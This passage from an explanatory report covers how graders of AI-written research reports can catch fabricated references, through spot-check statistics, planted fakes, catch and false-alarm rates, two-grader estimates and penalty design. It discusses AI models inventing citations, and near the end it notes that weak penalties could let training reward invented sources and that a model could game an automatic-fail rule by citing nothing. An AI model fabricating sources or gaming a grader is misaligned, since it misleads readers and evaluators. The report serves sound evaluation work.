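| 8 | 69% | 92% | 99.8% | 12 |

Two fakes among 40 references is a fabrication rate of 5%, and eight is 20%. Spot checks are good at exposing reports with many fakes. If eight of the 40 are fake, checking 12 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. Spot checks are poor at finding one or two fakes in an otherwise sound list, so a grader who needs to be confident that there are none may as well check every reference. Spot checks are more useful when fakes are clustered, because eight fakes in one report are much easier to find than two in each of four reports.

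These figures assume that the grader recognises every fake they look up. If they recognise each one with probability *c*, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − Σ (1 − *c*)ʲ × C(*k*, *j*) × C(*N* − *k*, *n* − *j*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where the sum runs over *j*, the number of fakes in the sample. With two fakes and a *c* of 80%, ten checks give a 36% chance instead of 44%, and 31 checks give 86% instead of 95%. Even checking all 40 references gives only 96%.

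This formula assumes that a grader's misses are independent, but they may all have the same cause. A grader who only confirms that links open will miss every fake like the CodeMixBench reference, no matter how many references they check. Adding the author comparison would then help more than checking more references.

### What a clean sample shows

If a large collection of references has a fabrication rate of *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all real is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

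*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. If a grader finds no fakes among *n* references, the 95% upper bound on the fabrication rate is about 3/*n*. The bound is about 10% after 30 clean references and 1% after 300. With an imperfect check it rises to about 3/(*cn*), so 300 clean references and a *c* of 80% give 1.25%.

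For a single report, the exact formula is better. If a grader checks ten of 40 references and all ten are real, the grader can rule out ten or more fakes among the other 30 with 95% confidence, but can't rule out nine. Ten real references are therefore weak evidence that the report has no fakes.

The rule of three also assumes that the grader drew each reference independently from the whole collection. Suppose three quarters of a model's reports have no fake references and 20% of the references in the rest are fake, for an overall rate of 5%. A grader who checks all 320 references in eight reports has a 10% chance of picking only reports without fakes. The rule would then give an upper bound of just under 1%, about a fifth of the true rate. Checking a few references in each of many reports makes this mistake much less likely.

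### Random or targeted checks

Instead of choosing references at random, graders can start with the ones that carry the argument, such as the invented Cross case in the NCOSE motion, because a fake does the most damage there. They can also check recent and obscure works, which models invent more often than famous ones, and entries without identifiers, which are harder to trace. Other errors in the reference list are also a warning sign. Of the two surveys with the most fabricated references in İlter's audit, one also had the most faulty identifiers, and the other had the most titles that only partly matched a real work.

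Targeting can make a spot check much more effective. Suppose a report has two fakes among 40 references, and each has a 60% chance of being among the ten that the grader considers most important or most risky. Fifteen random checks would find at least one fake 62% of the time. Checking the ten targeted references and five random ones from the other 30 would find at least one 89% of the time. The 60% is an assumption, but if the warning signs turn out to be worthless, the targeted plan would still have a 62% chance of finding a fake. Targeting does worse than random checks only if the fakes look safer than the real references, which could happen with chimeric references that use famous names.

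However, a grader can't use targeted checks to estimate how common fakes are. If a report has 40 references, four of them fake, and three of the fakes are among the ten riskiest references, checking those ten gives an estimate of 30% when the true rate is 10%. The grader can't correct for this without knowing how much more likely the chosen references were to be fake. In a random sample, every reference has the same chance of selection, so the share of fakes in the sample is right on average.

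A grader who records targeted and random checks separately can still combine them into one estimate. Each fake found among the targeted references counts once, and the rate in the random sample applies only to the references the grader did not target. If a grader finds three fakes among ten targeted references in a list of 40, and one among ten chosen at random from the other 30, the estimated total is 3 + 30 × 1/10 = 6, or 15% of the list. An estimate from one report is very rough, so it's better to pool results from many reports. Even two fakes in 100 random checks are consistent with any rate from 0.6% to 7%.

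For an AI-written report with 40 references, a reasonable plan would be 15 checks:

- the five references that matter most to the conclusions
- the five others that look riskiest
- five chosen by a random number generator from the remaining 30

At two minutes each, the existence checks would take about half an hour. The support check takes longer, so a grader who is short of time could limit it to the first and last groups. If any of the 15 is fabricated, the grader should check the other 25 as well, because fakes cluster. Any fakes among those 25 matter for the verdict on the report, but the grader should estimate the rate from the random sample alone.

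After 60 reports, the grader will have made 300 random checks, spread widely enough to avoid most of the clustering problem. If all 300 references are real, the fabrication rate among references that did not look important or risky is probably below about 1%.

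## How can a grading panel measure and raise its own catch rate?

A spot check works only if graders recognise the fakes they look up. A panel can measure how often they do by planting fakes and counting how many the graders flag.

### What graders of AI reports check now

Evaluations of AI research reports often don't check whether the cited sources exist. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for systems that write such reports, ten PhD-level graders assessed 72 reports, with three graders per report. They scored breadth, depth and overall quality from 1 to 10, but did not score the references.

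Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts, who earned about $31 an hour, check some of the citations. The experts took 45–50 minutes to rank three reports by overall quality, and 90 minutes when they also rated each report's relevance and coverage and compared five to eight central claims with the cited evidence. That evidence came from the report under review, so an invented source with an invented excerpt could pass. Looking up every reference in three reports, with 40 references each, would take another four hours at two minutes per reference.

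Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors through systems of AI agents that pass information to one another. Two graduate students labelled 50 sentences by comparing each with the text the agent had received, and a third settled disagreements. The method assumes that this text is faithful to its sources, so the students had no reason to look the sources up.

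The medical graders in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) search the web for their own sources, typically one to three, and record the links. They can answer "I can't assess" if about ten minutes of searching turns up nothing reasonable. This is a good way to check whether an answer is correct, but a correct answer with an invented reference could still pass.

### Why agreement doesn't measure detection

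Panels usually report how often their graders agree. Hwang's experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports 55% of the time, and the experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) did so 71% of the time. These figures show how subjective overall quality is. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that graders catch fabricated references, because two graders who accept every reference also agree perfectly.

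Cohen's kappa is a common measure that allows for chance agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in human peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of 568 points, but kappa was only 0.12. Chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement, because the scientists called nearly every point correct.

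Hirsch's students had a much better kappa of 0.71. But kappa can't reveal errors that both graders make. If neither compares author names, they will give every chimeric reference the same wrong grade.

### Planting known fakes

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD students check claims in AI reports and hid test claims among them. The students were specialists who had posed the research questions, and they knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. About a quarter of the claims were tests, and roughly four in five of those were false. The students judged only 60.8% of the tests correctly.

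That figure covers planted faulty reasoning and exaggerated conclusions as well as invented or swapped sources, so it isn't a catch rate for fabricated references alone. The study does show that seeding is practical and that specialists can do badly even when they expect a test.

A panel could measure its catch rate by planting fake references among real ones. Its organisers would first need references they know to be real. Shi and colleagues labelled a reference real only if they could confidently identify a work with matching core details, and they did all the labelling themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. The organisers would then add fakes of every kind, in the same format as the real entries.

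An invented title could accidentally match a real work. Naboulsi had to rule this out when writing questions about works that don't exist. Software compared each candidate title with four databases and rejected even partial matches. It then rejected titles too close in meaning to those of real works.

Suppose that a grader checks 100 references, 20 of them planted fakes.

| Kind of reference | Number | Flagged |
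|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 5 | 5 |
| Invented title with another work's identifier | 5 | 4 |
| Altered title and authors with the real work's identifier | 5 | 2 |
| Real title and identifier with invented authors | 5 | 1 |
| Real | 80 | 4 |

The grader caught 12 of the 20 fakes, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from 39% to 78%, so this test can't distinguish a mediocre grader from a fairly good one. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to 50–69%. The results for each kind of fake are even less precise, since one catch in five is consistent with a catch rate from 4% to 62%. They still suggest that this grader searches for titles and opens links but doesn't compare authors, which is easy to correct.

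The organisers also have to decide how many fakes to plant. A test with 20% fakes gives quick results but may make graders more alert than usual, because people tend to miss rare targets. One planted fake in each of 100 reports would be closer to ordinary work and would still measure the panel's overall catch rate well. The organisers must remove the planted references before anyone uses the scores, or a model will lose marks for fakes it didn't write.

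### Why the real references count too

The panel can use the real references in the test to measure the false alarm rate, because a catch rate means little without it. In the example above, the grader wrongly flagged 4 of 80 real references, or 5%.

Huang's test shows why a single accuracy figure can't replace the two rates. Of the 143 test claims, 120 had planted errors, so a student who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, well above the actual 60.8%. That 60.8% could mean the students caught anywhere from 53% of the planted errors, if they accepted all 23 true claims, to 73%, if they rejected all 23.

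A panel that knows both rates can also correct its estimate of how often a model invents references. If the panel flags a share *q* of all references, then *q* = *cb* + *f*(1 − *b*), where *c* is the catch rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate. Solving for the base rate gives

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

If the panel in the example flags 8% of a model's references, the corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 5.5%. The correction works only if the planted fakes are about as hard to spot as the model's own. It is also useless when *q* is close to *f*, because nearly all the flags are then false alarms, as they were in İlter's first audit.

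### When 96% accuracy means little

Naboulsi had a similar problem with software. The study used a language model with web search to judge which of the models' citations were fabricated. Naboulsi had decided in advance to use this judge at scale only if its verdicts matched hand-checked labels at least 90% of the time. On 50 citations, they matched 96% of the time.

Of the 50 citations, 44 were real, so a judge that answered "real" every time would have scored 88%. The actual judge got only four more right, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The test had too few fakes to show that the judge could detect them.

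Naboulsi therefore labelled another 150 citations by hand and found that 73 were fabricated. The judge caught 57 of the 73 (78%, with a 95% interval of 67–86%), and its precision was also 78%. After weighting for how Naboulsi had chosen the sample, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for answering "real" every time. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. The second set came from different models, and Naboulsi deliberately included many more fakes in it, so the drop from 96% to 72% doesn't mean that the judge got worse.

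One person assigned all the labels, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. The judge also became stricter partway through the study. On questions about well-known works, the share of citations it accepted as real fell from 66% to 55%, though the mix of material had hardly changed. Human graders can change too, and Huang's team noticed that attention faded over long sessions. So a panel should repeat its seeded test regularly rather than rely on the first week's result.

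### Estimating what two graders both missed

A panel can get a rough estimate without planting anything if two graders check the same references independently. Suppose that grader A finds 12 fakes, grader B finds 10, and eight are on both lists. B found eight of A's 12, which suggests that B catches about two thirds of all fakes. If B's 10 are two thirds of the total, there are 15:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

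If one reviewer finds 12 fake citations and another finds 10, with 8 in common, together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different fakes. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so they probably both missed about one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With six shared fakes instead of eight, the estimated total would be 20.

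The formula assumes that the fakes grader A catches are no easier for grader B than the fakes A misses. In practice, some fakes are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 25 fakes, and 10 of them are chimeric references that neither grader would spot. The graders could still find 12 and 10 of the other 15, with eight in common, and the formula would again give 15. Having caught 14 between them, they would think they had missed one fake when they had missed 11.

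The estimate also runs low if the graders talk to each other or if B sees A's flags, because both increase the overlap between their flags. In Huang's pilot work, second graders from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. False alarms also distort the estimate, so someone should confirm the flags before counting them.

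Planted fakes can reveal blind spots that graders share. If grader A catches 80% of them, grader B catches 67%, and their misses are independent, about 7% should get past both. If 20% get past both, the two-grader estimate is far too low. Pairing graders who work differently should help, for example one who searches for titles and one who compares the reference with the publisher's page.

### Does training help?

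Graders often practise on examples before they start. Hirsch's students had an orientation session and calibration tasks, and Huang's experts completed a short exercise on what counts as supported. This practice may not teach graders to check references. If people wrote the example answers, nearly all the references will be real, so a trainee who never opens one will do as well as one who opens them all. The simplest remedy is to add AI answers containing confirmed fake references to the practice set, including some answers that are otherwise excellent.

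There is little evidence on how much this would help. *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, from the University of Michigan Library, describes the closest test. Students in two chemistry courses wrote essays with chatbots and had to verify every reference the chatbots suggested. A library lecture warned them about invented references and showed them how to look up the details. Of the 456 chatbot references, 47% had at least one fabricated element. The fabricated element was usually the year, issue or volume, so many of these references were probably real works with errors.

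Despite the lecture and the instructions to check references, 49% of the students' final reports contained fabricated ones. The exercise had no comparison group, so the lecture may have helped, and students aren't expert graders. But these students knew that fakes were common and often spent more than an hour checking. Trained peer reviewers have also improved only slightly, so telling graders to verify references is unlikely to be enough.

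The library recommends checkpoints that show the verification was done. A grading panel could require graders to link to the matching record for every reference they pass. This makes it harder to skip the search, and an organiser can check a few links afterwards. Feedback on planted fakes is also promising, because it shows graders which kinds they miss.

The panel can test the effect of feedback by showing a random half of its graders the fakes they missed and then giving everyone new fakes. Detecting an increase in the catch rate from 60% to 75% would take about 150 planted fakes in each group, or more if graders differ widely.

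### Who should check the references?

Suppose a report has 40 references, two of them fake. A person needs two minutes to confirm a real reference and ten minutes to investigate a suspicious one. They recognise 80% of the fakes they look up. Software catches 97% of the fakes and wrongly flags 3% of the real references.

| Arrangement | Total time | Fakes that someone catches |
|---|---|---|
| Three graders each check every reference | 4.8 hours | 80–99% |
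| One person checks for the whole panel | 1.6 hours | 80% |
| Software flags and one person confirms | 0.5 hours | 78% |

Three graders who each catch 80% of the fakes will together catch 99% if their misses are independent, but only 80% if they all miss the same ones. In that case, the panel pays for three graders but catches no more than one would. One person using software catches almost as many fakes as a person checking alone, in a third of the time. That person may do better than 80%, because the software can show the closest real record next to the suspicious reference.

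Huang's team has some evidence that people and software do better together. Experts working alone judged 61% of the test claims correctly. They then saw the verdicts and reasons of an AI checker that had judged 73% of them correctly, and their accuracy rose to 80%. The experts accepted 80% of the checker's valid corrections and rejected 83% of its mistaken ones. Two further rounds with stronger checkers raised accuracy to 90.9%.

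The experts saw the same claims repeatedly, and no comparison group rechecked them without software. But in the first round, the experts never corrected a mistake the checker had also made, so rechecking alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

The main risk of this arrangement is that nobody checks the references the software passes. In Naboulsi's study, the judge initially skipped citations that a simpler database check had accepted as real. When Naboulsi checked 20 of them by hand, only 12 of the verdicts were right. Naboulsi then had the judge examine 6,852 of these citations and corrected the study's results.

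A sensible arrangement for most panels would be to run software on every reference and have one named person investigate the flagged references and a random sample of those that passed. Naming the person matters because several lawyers in the court cases assumed that a colleague had done the checking. The other graders can then spend their time checking whether each source supports the claim it is cited for, which depends more on expertise.

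### How much should a fake cost?

If a panel gives only an overall score, good writing can make up for invented sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* notes that the Gemini research system with the highest rate of invented web addresses also had a top quality score on the benchmark. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues studied averages four scores, two of which concern citations, so a report with perfect content and worthless citations would still get 50%. It can also give half credit for a citation when only the source's title is available, which is reasonable for a real paper behind a paywall, but an invented title could earn the same credit.

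An automatic fail for any fabricated reference suits documents that someone will file in court or use to treat patients, but it requires a very low false alarm rate. If a panel wrongly flags 0.5% of real references, it will fail 18% of reports that have 40 real references and no fakes. At 5%, it will fail 87% of them. A second person should therefore confirm that a flagged reference is fake before the report fails. The rule also treats one fake the same as 20. A model could avoid failing by citing nothing, so the panel would need to require sources as well.

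A deduction keeps more information, but its size should depend on the catch rate. Suppose that a citation earns *g* points when it looks genuine, a fake costs *d* points when a grader catches it, and leaving the claim uncited earns nothing. With a catch rate *r*, an invented citation earns (1 − *r*)*g* − *rd* on average. This is negative only if

*d* > *g*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

To keep training from rewarding invented sources, the deduction for a caught fabrication must be more than two thirds of the credit for a citation if the panel catches 60% of fabrications, and more than 19 times the credit if it catches 5%. A panel that seldom looks references up would therefore need extremely harsh penalties, which would also apply to every real citation wrongly flagged as fake, so raising the catch rate is a much better solution.

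A separate reference score is the most informative way to compare models. It should include how many references the panel checked, confirmed as fabricated and left unresolved, along with the panel's catch rate and false alarm rate from its latest seeded test. Developers who need a single number for training can still apply a deduction afterwards and adjust it when the catch rate changes.
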